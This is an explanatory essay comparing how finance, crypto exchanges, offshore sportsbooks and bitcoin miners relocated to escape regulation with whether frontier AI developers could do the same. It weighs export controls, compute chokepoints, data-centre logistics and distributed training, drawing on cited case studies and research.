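# Whether frontier AI training can flee regulation as finance, crypto and online gambling did

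## How regulated businesses moved abroad and how states reached them

Regulatory flight is the move of a business, or part of one, to another country to escape a rule. The home state is the country it leaves, and the host state is the country where it settles. Investment funds, cryptocurrency exchanges and betting sites are the familiar modern cases, but the practice is much older. In the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala gives the example of merchants who docked a few miles along the coast to avoid a king's tax. Marwala thinks AI developers may do something similar when one country's safety audits become too burdensome.

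Many businesses threaten to leave and then stay. When US crypto firms warned that strict rules would drive them to the Bahamas or Dubai, Schwartz (2023) pointed out that bankers had used the same argument for years. In *Exporting Standards*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2014) noted that factories had not moved in large numbers to countries with lax pollution rules, nor had capital fled higher corporate taxes on a large scale.

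A business that leaves may still be within its home state's reach. Reach means a state's practical ability to do something about a project, and it has four parts. The state has to find the project and identify the responsible people or company it could fine, sue or arrest. It also has to control something the project needs, such as customers, bank accounts, equipment or staff, and act before the harm happens. Legal authority alone gives a state none of this. A court can issue a warrant for a man in Costa Rica, for example, but the state may still have to wait until he travels before it can arrest him.

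### Share listings, a crypto exchange and a sportsbook

Moving abroad in finance usually means moving a registration or a sum of money. After the Enron accounting scandal, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which set strict standards of corporate governance for companies listed on its stock exchanges. A foreign company could avoid them by listing its shares in another country, which takes lawyers and filings but leaves its factories, staff and customers where they were. It is unsettled whether many did. Bradford describes a debate over whether the Act drove foreign listings away from US exchanges or raised standards worldwide. There is firmer evidence that rich people move their wealth abroad, which they can do without moving themselves. Henry Josephson's *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* cites the Panama Papers, a huge leak of offshore financial records,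 as confirmation that they move money to countries with laxer tax laws.

Binance, an exchange for bitcoin and other digital currencies, moved faster and more often. Changpeng Zhao launched it in 2017, and within months China shut down its domestic exchanges. According to Huang, in *How China's crackdown helped Binance become the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange*, Zhao quickly moved the headquarters and servers to Tokyo. Zhao says, in an account collected by ForkLog, that the team and servers had left the mainland a week before the ban. Japan's regulator prepared a warning in March 2018, and Meyer (2018) reported that Binance had pulled staff out of its Japanese office and was planning a new one in Malta. Two years later, according to White, Malta announced that Binance had no licence there either. The customers did not move, and more of them lived in the United States than in any other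 country.

BetonSports is an example of a gambling business that moved abroad. Gary Kaplan ran a sportsbook, a business that takes bets on games, in New York City in the early 1990s. After he was arrested on state gambling charges in May 1993, he moved the operation to Florida and eventually to Costa Rica, according to the charges in the Department of Justice's *Eleven Individuals and Four Corporations Indicted on Racketeering, Conspiracy and Fraud Charges* (2006). Much of the business stayed in the United States. The bettors were American, and according to the prosecutors' account, reprinted in the Riverfront Times, the toll-free telephone lines ended in Houston or Miami, where a satellite or cable link carried the calls on to Costa Rica. Some of the web servers were also in Miami and were controlled remotely from abroad.

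### Why leaving was cheap

Very little had to cross a border. An exchange is a program that matches buyers with sellers, plus a record of who owns what. A sportsbook is a set of odds and a list of accounts. Both will run on a rented server almost anywhere, and a customer who deals with the business by telephone or browser has no particular reason to notice that it has moved. (Bitcoin miners, who had to ship truckloads of machines out of China in 2021, are the exception within crypto.)

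Small staffs also helped businesses move, although they were not always as small as people tend to assume. BetonSports employed about 1,700 people in Costa Rica by 2004, and Binance said in March 2025 that it had 1,000 in the United Arab Emirates (Weiss, 2025, *Binance has been proudly nomadic for years*). Those numbers are modest relative to the money the companies handled. The kind of work probably mattered more than the headcount. Much of the work at BetonSports must have been taking bets over the telephone, and a company can recruit and train people for that in many countries.

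Host countries were also easy to find, so a firm did not need any one government to stay friendly for long. Kaplan set up entities in Aruba and Antigua before he settled on Costa Rica. Binance moved through Tokyo, Singapore, Taiwan and Malta, and then for several years claimed to have no headquarters. "Wherever I sit is going to be the Binance office," Zhao said in 2020.

Finally, the harm came in small, repeated amounts. In the year to January 2004, BetonSports took more than 10 million bets worth just over a billion dollars, or about $100 a bet. No single bet was a public emergency. A state that caught up with the company ten years late had already failed many people, but it could still prevent the next year's losses and recover some of the proceeds. This made it easier for companies to leave, because the home state had no pressing reason to act quickly. It also made the state's eventual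 success look better than it would have if preventing the harm had depended on acting in the first year.

### What states did about it

States reached these firms mainly through the market-access rule, which binds any firm serving a country's customers, wherever the firm is. The firm must either meet the rule or give up those customers. According to Bradford, this works only if the market is worth more to the firm than the cost of complying, regulators can detect violations and impose real penalties, and the state wants strict rules in the first place. Her example of failure is a European Union directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars. It changed what Korean and Japanese carmakers did, because they had a strong presence in Europe, but made almost no difference to US carmakers, who sold virtually no cars there.

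The rule also has to apply to something that cannot move. Bradford calls capital an elastic target and a consumer market an inelastic one. A company can incorporate elsewhere, a shipping line can sail under another country's flag, and traders can move to another financial centre if a government taxes their transactions, but several hundred million European shoppers will stay in Europe. Josephson adds the example of hazardous waste, which producers ship to a country with weaker disposal rules. In a later interview in *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) used the distinction to explain a difference between the two big Western regulators: the United States had concentrated on finance, which can leave, and the EU on consumer goods and the environment.

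But moving abroad can free a business from one rule and not from another. Binance escaped China's ban on operating exchanges by taking its exchange elsewhere. US law attached duties to serving Americans, so they applied wherever the company was based. According to the Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*, having US customers obliged Binance to register with the Treasury's financial-crime office and to run an effective programme against money laundering. In 2019 Binance announced that it would block US customers, but it tried to keep the most valuable ones. Executives planned to help them open new accounts in the name of offshore entities, and employees phoned them to encourage answers suggesting that they lived outside the US. US users brought in more than $1.6 billion in profit between August 2017 and October 2022. In November 2023 the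 company pleaded guilty and accepted $4.3 billion in penalties and an outside compliance monitor for three years. Zhao also pleaded guilty and resigned.

Binance had also made it hard to tell who was responsible for it. The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, sued in March 2023 and complained of a "maze of corporate entities". According to Fortune (2023), the complaint alleged that the maze had confused the firm's own chief strategy officer, who once called Binance a Canadian company. The regulator's chairman said that no location, "or claimed lack of location", would stop his agency (Courthouse News). He could say so with some confidence because the man who ran Binance was publicly known and gave interviews, even though its subsidiaries and addresses were unclear.

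States can also act against the intermediaries that offshore businesses rely on. On the day prosecutors unsealed the BetonSports indictment, a federal judge ordered the company to stop taking American bets, and the FBI began sending letters telling four telephone companies to cut off its lines. That October, Congress passed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, which barred betting businesses from accepting card payments and bank transfers for unlawful online bets and told regulators to make banks and card networks block those payments. None of these measures required anything of Costa Rica. The telephone companies and banks were within US jurisdiction, and an offshore bookmaker with American customers could hardly operate without them.

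The third tool was arrest, which depended on executives having ordinary reasons to travel. US authorities arrested David Carruthers, the chief executive of BetonSports, in July 2006 during a layover at Dallas/Fort Worth airport, according to JURIST's *Federal indictment of online gambling outfits announced* (2006). Within weeks the company had cut off American access to its sites, InternetNews' *Former BetonSports CEO Pleads Not Guilty* reported. Kaplan stayed abroad and was arrested in the Dominican Republic in March 2007. He later wired $43.65 million from a Swiss account to a US court, and prosecutors thanked Switzerland and Jersey, where trusts had held his money, for their help. A prosecutor quoted in the International Business Times' *BetOnSports founder gets 51 months in U.S. prison* said his whole business model was a bet that the United States could not or would not enforce its laws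 against him.

In October 2025 a court sentenced a Californian, Christopher Scott King, to 21 months after he admitted running an unlicensed bookmaking business from Los Angeles County through a betting website in Costa Rica, The Tico Times (2026) reported. The arrangement had worked fairly well for about ten years, but US authorities could reach King because he lived in California. Such prosecutions make offshore betting riskier for the people who run it but have not ended it, and others still operate this way.

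Filippo Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe this pattern with a simple model and apply it to AI. A government decides whether to regulate, and if it does, each company decides whether to comply or evade. If a company evades, the government either tolerates it or steps up enforcement, such as by extending its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. The company can then give in or leave the market, as Google did in China rather than censor its results. Binance's dealings with the United States followed this sequence closely. It had a duty to register, pretended to leave the market, was sued and pleaded guilty. The model is less useful for a company that evades a country's rule without selling anything there, because the step of extending the law abroad depends on some effect at home.

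### What a developer would be moving

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called its weights, which are set by training. During training, computers run text or other data through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired output, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this for weeks or months. Frontier training produces a model at or near the highest capability of its time. "Compute" means both the total calculation this takes and the computing power available to do it.

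Compute comes from specialised chips, which developers install in very large numbers in data centres. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the performance of a single H100 processor from the American chip designer NVIDIA. Once training is over, the model's weights are a file that anyone who holds it can copy, so a finished model can be moved about as easily as a betting site's software. Training a model, however, requires a great deal of equipment in a fixed place, and the Binance and BetonSports cases involved nothing comparable.

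More equipment and more suppliers also give a state more points at which it might intervene. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) covers the possible targets, from chip manufacturers to users, and discusses the advantages and limitations of regulating each.

A market-access rule would apply close to the users. Josephson considered one such rule, under which California would require safety features in any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. He put the chance that developers would build to that standard everywhere at about 20 percent, compared with about 80 percent for a rule on personal data used in training. One reason was that the public seemed to have little appetite for regulating large models when he wrote. A more durable reason is that a developer can save a copy of a model partway through training, while it is still under the limit, sell that copy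 in California, and keep training the version it sells everywhere else. The rule would then govern what Californians could buy without affecting the larger training run.

### Three ways to relocate a training project

"Moving abroad" can mean quite different things for an AI developer, and a state's reach differs a good deal between them.

The whole company may move to the host state, taking its legal seat, executives, researchers and future training, much as Kaplan's operation moved to Costa Rica. Such a departure is hard to hide, so the home state knows who has gone and roughly where. It loses the everyday powers it has over a resident company, such as sending inspectors, demanding documents or withdrawing a licence, but it can still use access to its market as leverage for as long as the company wants to sell there.

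A company may also stay and build only its new data centres abroad. The firm and its staff remain under the home state's law, and a court can still order the executives to act on machines they control in another country. Companies also build abroad for cheap electricity or land, so doing this is not always flight. It is flight when the home state's rule covers computers on its own soil and the company chooses a foreign site to avoid that rule.

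The last possibility is a secret project abroad whose owners hide behind other companies. Binance is only a partial precedent. It obscured its structure but could not hide its existence, because an exchange has to attract customers from its first day. A training project needs no customers until the model is finished, and it may never need any if the owners plan to use the model themselves. Until it has customers, there are no sales for a market-access rule to block, which is one reason to doubt that such a rule could prevent a catastrophe. The home state would have to find the project through its chips, electricity use or staff.

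## Three views on whether AI developers can escape by moving

Few people have written about AI developers leaving a country to avoid its rules, and they disagree sharply. Some expect AI to go offshore much as money did. Others think a frontier developer could not leave the United States, or would arrive abroad with too little left to compete. People have also made several arguments, usually separately, that a project abroad would be harder to stop than BetonSports or Binance was.

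### AI as the next offshore industry

In *Offshore*, Nussbaum (2023), a former intelligence analyst for New York State, makes the closest comparison with finance. He thought that people who compared AI with nuclear weapons were neglecting a useful parallel with money laundering. In his example, an oligarch has looted a Russian mining company. A trust in Liechtenstein owns a shell company in Jersey, which controls more shell companies in the Cayman Islands, and these own a yacht in Sardinia and a flat in Miami. The arrangement puts the oligarch out of reach of the tax authorities and courts in all of those places.

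Nussbaum then describes the same kind of arrangement for AI. In his example, a firm wants to produce misinformation about a neighbouring country's election and sell it to one of the parties, but its own country forbids this. So a holding company in Bermuda licenses an algorithm from an Irish firm, buys training data from a country with weak privacy law, leases a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to Guernsey. He argues that AI suits this arrangement because, like money, it moves almost instantly and is hard to find or seize across borders. The rules also differ from country to country, which gives lawyers and consultants many differences to exploit. He expects enough companies to do this to seriously undermine regulation, though not every company.

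The Bermuda arrangement mainly makes it hard to identify who is responsible, and does less to reduce what the firm needs to operate. Its only large physical component is a data centre, which the firm leases to run an algorithm it gets from someone else. A frontier developer would need a far bigger data centre for weeks or months, and the landlord would almost certainly notice.

Nussbaum uses merchant shipping to argue that businesses with heavy equipment can still escape regulation. Owners register a disproportionate number of large ships in a few small countries, such as Panama and Liberia, to avoid stricter rules on safety, tax and working conditions. Sailors call these registrations flags of convenience. Owners escape the rules even though their ships are enormous and easy to track, so Nussbaum concludes that something as virtual as an AI system should be even harder to constrain.

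More than half of the world's merchant shipping capacity now sails under the flag of Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands or Hong Kong, according to Human Progress' *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI*, an essay first published in The Daily Economy in July 2025. The US share has fallen from 50 percent in the 1950s to 0.57 percent. The essay argues that a similar movement in AI is healthy because governments should compete for AI companies as burger chains compete for customers.

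These figures count registrations, which are the part of a shipping business that moves most easily. A ship with a Liberian flag still has to enter ports, where the host country can inspect it and detain it if it is unsafe. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, the United States phased in a requirement that oil tankers entering its waters have double hulls, whatever flag they flew. Ships also refuel at a few large hubs, such as Singapore and Rotterdam, and most get liability cover from a small group of mutual insurers. When the G7 countries capped the price of Russian oil in 2022, they enforced the cap largely by forbidding their insurers and shipping firms to handle cargoes sold above it. Russia got around these controls on services, but to do so it had to assemble a fleet of old tankers with obscure owners and doubtful insurance, which was much harder than changing flags.

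Nussbaum is right that visibility alone did not bring the ships back under stricter laws, since being able to find a ship is different from being able to control it. But the owners stayed open to pressure from whoever controlled what their ships needed, and that part of the comparison counts against him. An AI company that reincorporated in Singapore and kept its chips in Texas would have changed only its legal home, the equivalent of a ship's flag. A company that moved its chips as well would be better placed than a shipowner, because a data centre never has to call at a port. It would still need new chips and spare parts, so whoever controlled their supply could put pressure on it.

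The Human Progress essay names four countries that could serve as flags of convenience for AI. Singapore has low corporate taxes, strong legal protections and research grants. Estonia doesn't tax reinvested profits and lets founders incorporate online. The United Arab Emirates offers corporate tax rates of zero to nine percent and quick company formation, and El Salvador exempts technology companies from taxes on income, capital gains and imports. These advantages would matter to small startups, which are the essay's main subject, but tax rates and paperwork are not what limits frontier training. Estonia would also be a poor refuge from AI regulation because it belongs to the European Union, where the AI Act applies. The essay asserts that competition cut the cost of AI models from $100 million to $30 in under 60 days, but no developer has trained a frontier model for anything near $30. If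 that were possible, small countries everywhere could host frontier training.

Nussbaum is more careful about this, conceding in 2023 that the most effective systems were large, expensive and owned by firms with much to lose. But he forecast that models would get smaller and cheaper and spread to less scrupulous organisations. His remedies also come from finance. Governments would make big technology companies police misuse, as banks must, and would rely on international task forces, journalists and whistleblowers. He warns that this may not work very well, because it has not done so against money laundering.

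### Why a frontier company might be unable to leave

The opposite argument starts from the size and needs of today's leading companies. Woodruff made this argument in February 2026 in *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, written for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. He imagines a US developer that wants to leave, perhaps because of strict federal rules (including rules meant to prevent a catastrophe) or because the government has used its powers against the company.

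He also assumes that the company wants to be free of all US leverage, which is hard to achieve. If it opened a head office in Toronto but kept renting computers from Amazon or Microsoft, the US government could still act through the cloud provider. To become independent, the company would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property, including its model weights.

The president does not need Congress's approval to stop AI companies from moving their chips abroad. AI chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on sending sensitive goods abroad. Under those rules, a company that ships chips to its own building in another country is exporting them, even though it sells nothing. Smuggling would not get around the rules, because smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, and Woodruff thinks a frontier company would have to move millions,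 out of data centres that the government could easily watch.

Woodruff turns to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the law behind many US sanctions, to stop the money. The Act lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest if he finds an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. The government has read that condition broadly, and Woodruff expects that it would cover frontier AI slipping out of US control. Even a company that left its chips behind and planned to buy new ones would have to pay a foreign landlord, sign a contract with a foreign power company and transfer its models to a foreign subsidiary, and the president could block each of those dealings. Breaking either set of rules is a crime that can lead to prison. Woodruff thinks a recent court ruling against President Trump's tariffs leaves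 this power intact, because tariffs are taxes and a freeze is an outright prohibition.

The company would also have to manage the move almost alone, because banks, cloud firms, shipping companies and advisers would face legal trouble for helping. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to coordinate, so it would be nearly impossible to keep the move secret.

A president probably could not stop individuals from leaving with their own savings. Woodruff calls this "cut losses and escape" and thinks the company would lose its competitive position unless it was already extremely far ahead. Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which supply most of the data centres, have almost all of their AI sites in the US, and those would stay behind. The government could threaten chip manufacturers' access to American equipment and software to press them not to sell replacements. Essentially every major international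 bank wants to do business in the US, so the emigrants would have trouble finding one to hold their money, and even paying salaries would be difficult. They would still have what they remembered, but Woodruff doubts that is enough to compete. If they also took the model weights, a very capable model would appear abroad with no large training run to explain it, and the US would have grounds to arrest the company's leaders.

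All of this depends on the president wanting to use these powers, and Woodruff thinks any likely president would. He compares a frontier developer leaving to Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada, and expects weeks of front-page coverage and demands for drastic action. He also thinks a friendly host state would offer little protection. The US has pressured foreign banks to disclose Americans' holdings, threatened allies to make them enforce chip restrictions against China, and used sanctions to make the EU comply with its Iran policy.

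He also concludes from the same laws that stopping a company from leaving is much easier than taking it over. A president needs Congress's approval to take private property, and the parts of the Defense Production Act that once offered a way around this have expired. A government might therefore be able to keep a developer inside its borders well before it could control what the developer did there.

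### Does Washington want to stop them?

An obvious difficulty is that the United States has been letting a lot of AI hardware go abroad. It has permitted sales of advanced chips to China, and American companies are building data centres in the Middle East. If commercial interests prevailed in those cases, they might also prevail when AI developers want to move.

Woodruff accepts the point as weak evidence against his view but replies that the cases differ. When NVIDIA sells chips abroad, the profits, jobs and tax revenue stay in the US, and officials can argue that foreign buyers come to depend on American technology. The US gets no such benefit when a developer leaves. The government can also tighten chip sales later if AI becomes more important, but it would struggle to make a company come back.

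This is a good reply about a sudden departure but a weaker one about a gradual move. A company could put each new data centre abroad for sound commercial reasons, so that the American share of its compute falls year by year. Each step would have American beneficiaries of the kind Woodruff describes, starting with the firm that sells the chips. He expects a backlash against gradual moves too, and cites a Biden administration rule that required companies to keep at least half of their compute in the US. The government has since rescinded that rule.

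Four months after Woodruff wrote, his argument faced something like a test. On 12 June 2026 the US developer Anthropic received an export control directive covering its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the US and the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. It did so late the same day, Fortune (2026) reported, while its less powerful models stayed available. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, described the controls as unprecedented.

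The order concerned who could use a model, and Anthropic was not trying to leave. But the order supports two of Woodruff's assumptions, that the executive can act against a frontier company within hours and that the company will obey. It also bears on whether the government would apply export rules to a trained model as well as to chips, a part of his case that had looked doubtful.

The administration lifted the controls on 30 June after a Commerce Department review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Michael Aaron Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, took the reversal as a sign that such a restriction is hard to sustain while other suppliers offer comparable capabilities. But Anthropic had by then agreed to additional safeguards, so the government may have lifted the controls because it got what it wanted.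 Some officials still favor export controls, and in October the Pentagon's Emil Michael said they could keep AI labs in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

The June order also led Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, to write to the European Commission urging the EU to explore Anthropic's "strategic establishment and participation" in Europe, according to Stanciuc's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026) notes that Pröll did not explain how this could happen and accepted that people would be sceptical. One reason for scepticism, given in The Recursive's *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (2026), is that a company that moved its offices and staff to Europe would still need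 American chips and cloud services, and Washington would have to control only one critical link to keep its leverage. The article puts the US share of frontier AI compute at roughly three-quarters and American giants' share of Europe's cloud market at around 70 percent.

Woodruff's argument is narrower than its conclusion may suggest. Woodruff mainly addresses how to prevent exit, and has less to offer on what a home state could do about a company already abroad with working chips and a protective host state. The argument also covers only the United States, which has most of the compute and a central place in world banking. A British or Canadian government trying to keep a developer would have much weaker versions of these powers. Blocking exit also wouldn't stop a project that starts abroad with foreign money and staff.

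### Threatening to leave

A company can benefit from a convincing threat to leave, even if it stays, because legislators may soften a strict rule if they fear it will drive the industry away. Crypto firms and bankers have both tried this. Woodruff, writing for Redwood Research, reports that AI companies have too, though he names no case. He concludes that the tactic should stop working because the executive branch can block the move. The Human Progress essay makes a similar threat on the industry's behalf, warning that if the US insists on licensing, Americans will watch the future "happen somewhere else".

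Threatening to withdraw a product is easier to follow through on than threatening to move. Nussbaum mentions that OpenAI temporarily cut off access to ChatGPT in Italy over regulatory questions. The company lost some Italian customers for a while but didn't have to move. A legislator who hears that a company may "leave" would do well to ask whether it means withdrawing its product, building its next data centre elsewhere or moving its whole business.

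Woodruff's conclusion is strongest when a company threatens to move its whole business abroad. It offers little help to an individual US state, because export controls do not stop a company from moving from California to Texas. Nussbaum points out that, in finance, Americans already incorporate in Delaware, set up trusts in South Dakota and live in Wyoming to get better treatment, and he sees little reason to think that state AI rules would fare much differently. The president's attitude also matters, because if Congress passed a safety law over his objections, a company might reasonably expect him to be slow to use emergency powers against firms that wanted to avoid it.

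### Why a project abroad might be harder to stop than a sportsbook

Woodruff's case depends on compute remaining a chokepoint, meaning an input with so few suppliers that a government can cut it off. Milton Mueller of the Georgia Institute of Technology doubts that governments can control AI this way. In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) argued that AI is an outgrowth of ordinary computing, made up of devices, networks, data and software around the world, and that no single state has supreme authority over the whole. A year later, in *It's just distributed computing*, he concluded that governing AI capabilities would require controlling all four elements, or "total control of distributed computing". He would regulate particular applications instead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of technical methods for controlling AI chips, calls this the strongest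 sceptical position in the literature and one that supporters of such controls have to answer.

Part of the answer is that a home state trying to stop one frontier training run needs to control only a few very large collections of specialised chips, not every laptop and web server. Mueller's objection has more force if developers can spread training across ordinary computers, and Ansari gives some reasons to think they might be able to.

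Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (weights) on computers on different continents, at ordinary internet speeds. In one project, INTELLECT-1, the machines synchronised their work only once every 38 minutes, a pattern that could help to disguise training. A developer could also divide a training run among several cloud companies so that no single company saw a large job, much as money launderers split up deposits. BLOOM, an older language model, took 5.8 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. According to a calculation by the research institute RAND, cited by Ansari, its developers could in theory have passed this off as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each.

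Hiding a training run this way gets harder as models grow. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and hiding a run of that size would take a thousand such jobs. Ansari also quotes researchers who find it unclear how far these methods can keep up with the frontier. The warning is that if distributed training continues to scale, frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade.

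Better training methods have a similar effect, because each year developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) supports regulating AI through compute but accepts that hardware and software progress will weaken many of the tools it describes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that owners may keep AI chips among ordinary computers or in sensitive military facilities. Yet the compute used for frontier systems has been doubling about every six months, according to Ansari.

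Whether developers can escape regulation by moving depends heavily on which models are dangerous. If only the most capable model of the day is dangerous, the project that produces it will probably stay enormous, and the obstacles Woodruff describes will still apply. But if every model above some fixed level of ability is dangerous, developers need less equipment every year to build one, and a project might eventually fit into the kind of offshore arrangement Nussbaum describes.

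Copying is a separate problem, because seizing a data centre does not recover copies of a model that a developer abroad has already distributed. In the BetonSports case, US authorities could end the company's American business by cutting off its telephone lines and arresting its managers. Ansari notes that nobody can recall or patch a model once its developer has released the weights publicly.

A developer can also use distillation, in which a large model is used to train a smaller, cheaper one. It could train the large model above a regulatory threshold, never release it, and sell only the smaller model, which stays below the threshold. The smaller model would satisfy a market-access rule without affecting the larger training run, like the half-trained copy in Josephson's California example. Such a rule would also not restrain owners who meant to do harm with the model themselves, since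 they would not need to sell anything.

These arguments come from different schools of thought. Mueller, for instance, denies that AI creates governance problems of its own, and his preferred rules for particular applications would do little about a developer who never offered an application to the public. Copying and private use matter only once a model exists. They make a completed project harder to undo than a sportsbook, but they do not help a developer get the chips and electricity to train a model.

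### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement arises because these writers have different cases in mind. Nussbaum pictures a firm that runs a model, the Human Progress essay a startup, and Woodruff a large company leaving the United States against the president's wishes, while Mueller is writing about computing in general. Each could be right about his own case. For a developer that wants to train a frontier model beyond its home state's reach, the answer depends on facts that people can investigate:

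- How large does the computer have to be, and does it have to stand in one place? Woodruff's case is strongest if the answer is millions of chips at a few sites. Mueller's gets stronger with every improvement in distributed training.
- Can the home state cut off the supply of chips, and how long could a project continue with the ones it already had? A cut-off that takes years to hurt would not stop a single training run.
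- Would a large project give itself away through its use of electricity, even if its owners hid behind the sort of company chain that Nussbaum describes?
- Would enough specialist staff follow the project abroad, and could the home state still punish them if they did?
- Is there a host state with enough power and money that would also stand up to pressure from the home state? Austria's letter shows that a government may make the invitation, which is the cheap part.
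- How soon after training could the worst harm occur? If the answer is weeks, a delay like the almost 14 years between Gary Kaplan's two arrests would be far too long.

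## How hard it is to move the computers

A frontier developer has far more equipment to move than Binance or BetonSports had. The research institute Epoch AI uses satellite images, building permits and company disclosures to estimate each data centre's IT power, the electrical capacity its computers need, excluding cooling. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, as the largest on 6 November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW). SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis was second at about 946 MW, but Epoch AI has since raised that estimate to 1,246 MW, which puts Colossus 2 first. For comparison, the whole city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

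### Cost and building time

The New Carlisle data centre has cost about $39.3 billion so far and holds the equivalent of 818,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical price of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. About $30 billion of that is for computers and $14 billion is for buildings, electrical and cooling equipment, labour and land. An owner who wanted to leave could in principle take the computers, but would have to abandon or sell most of the rest.

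The computers are not especially hard to ship. A gigawatt of NVIDIA's recent machines is roughly 5,000 racks, each a little over two metres tall, which is probably a few hundred truckloads. The harder part is building somewhere to put them. Builders began clearing land at New Carlisle in February 2024, had seven buildings running by June 2025 and had eighteen by October 2026. Colossus 2 went up much faster. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first land clearing to February 2025 and puts the site at 946 MW less than sixteen months later. Across the sites Epoch had tracked by late 2025, reaching a gigawatt of total power took between 1 and 3.6 years.

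Computers left idle during a move would cost their owner almost as much as running ones. In Epoch AI's model of a typical American site, a gigawatt of computers costs about $8.5 billion a year, and only about $0.6 billion of that is electricity, so keeping them in crates would cost something like $20 million a day. The owner would also fall behind, because the power of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continued, a developer that spent two years rebuilding a record-sized site abroad would end up with one about a fifth the size of the new record.

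Not every project needs a record-sized site, though. Developers also use their computers for experiments and for serving customers, and a project that only wanted to train one model could skip much of that work. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* finds that the largest single training run by electricity use drew just over 100 MW. The true figure may be higher, since developers disclose little about their newest models. Runs are also growing quickly. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimated that xAI trained Grok 4 on about 100,000 H100-equivalents and projected that the largest run two years later would need about 2.5 million. At Colossus 2's ratio of power to computing, that would take about 2,100 MW. Repeating the largest run of 2025 might therefore take a twentieth of the power needed for the largest run of 2027.

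### The bitcoin miners who left China

One part of the crypto industry did have heavy machines to move. Bitcoin "miners" maintain the currency's record of payments by competing to guess a number with specialised computers. About every ten minutes, one miner guesses correctly, adds the next batch of payments to the record and collects newly issued bitcoin. The machines do nothing else, and their main running cost is electricity. China had more than 75 percent of the world's bitcoin mining in September 2019 and still had the largest share in May 2021, when it announced that it would ban mining.

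The network's total computing power, or hashrate, fell to 57 exahashes per second (57 billion billion guesses per second) on 27 June 2021, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). Over June as a whole it fell 38 percent. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) noted that this was roughly China's share just before the crackdown, so it looked as if the Chinese miners had all switched off together.

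Bitcoin mining recovered from China's ban in about six months. By 21 December 2021 the network was back at 194 exahashes, close to its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248. The industry had officially disappeared from China, but between April and August 2021 the United States' share of mining rose from 17 to 35 percent and Kazakhstan's from 8 to 18 percent.

Kazakhstan borders China and had cheap coal power. For *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan*, Estecahandy (2023) spent three months interviewing people in the business there. Trucks full of mining machines came over the border from China. Enegix had just built the country's most powerful mining farm, with a capacity of 180 MW, and a sales manager there was getting dozens of calls a day from Chinese machine owners who wanted to rent space. A student at a party in Almaty found two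 rooms of a three-bedroom flat filled with running machines.

The electricity system could not meet the new demand. National demand in the first ten months of 2021 was 1,500 MW higher than a year earlier, and consumption for the year rose by 8 percent, compared with the usual 1 or 2 percent. Local power cuts began in the autumn. On 25 January 2022 southern Kazakhstan lost power for around twelve hours, along with Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan, which share its grid. Old power stations and weak lines between the north and south were partly responsible, but mining had also added a lot of load very quickly.

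Kazakhstan's government had already raised miners' taxes, and after the blackout it told most of them to stop. In February 2022 police and energy officials spent five days shutting farms with a combined capacity of 202 MW, and by mid-March the authorities had announced the closure of 106 farms, 51 of them by force. The closures were also partly political, since some of the owners named belonged to the circle of the former president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, whose influence his successor was trying to break. A law that took effect in April 2023 requires licences for both the site and the machines. Miners must also buy their electricity from abroad, which in practice means from Russia. The country's share of world mining had dropped to 13 percent by January 2022, before most of the closures.

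One small operator told Estecahandy that she had registered her farms in 2021 to pay the proper tax. Officials from the electricity company soon arrived with the police and told her to shut down. One policeman laughed and said they had found her because she had registered. Undeclared farms she knew about kept running.

### How many miners really left

Cambridge's figures show no Chinese mining in July or August 2021, but 30 exahashes per second in September, or 22 percent of the world total. China's share was still 21 percent in January 2022, second only to the United States. Taken at face value, these figures mean that Chinese miners secretly rebuilt a fifth of the world industry within a month.

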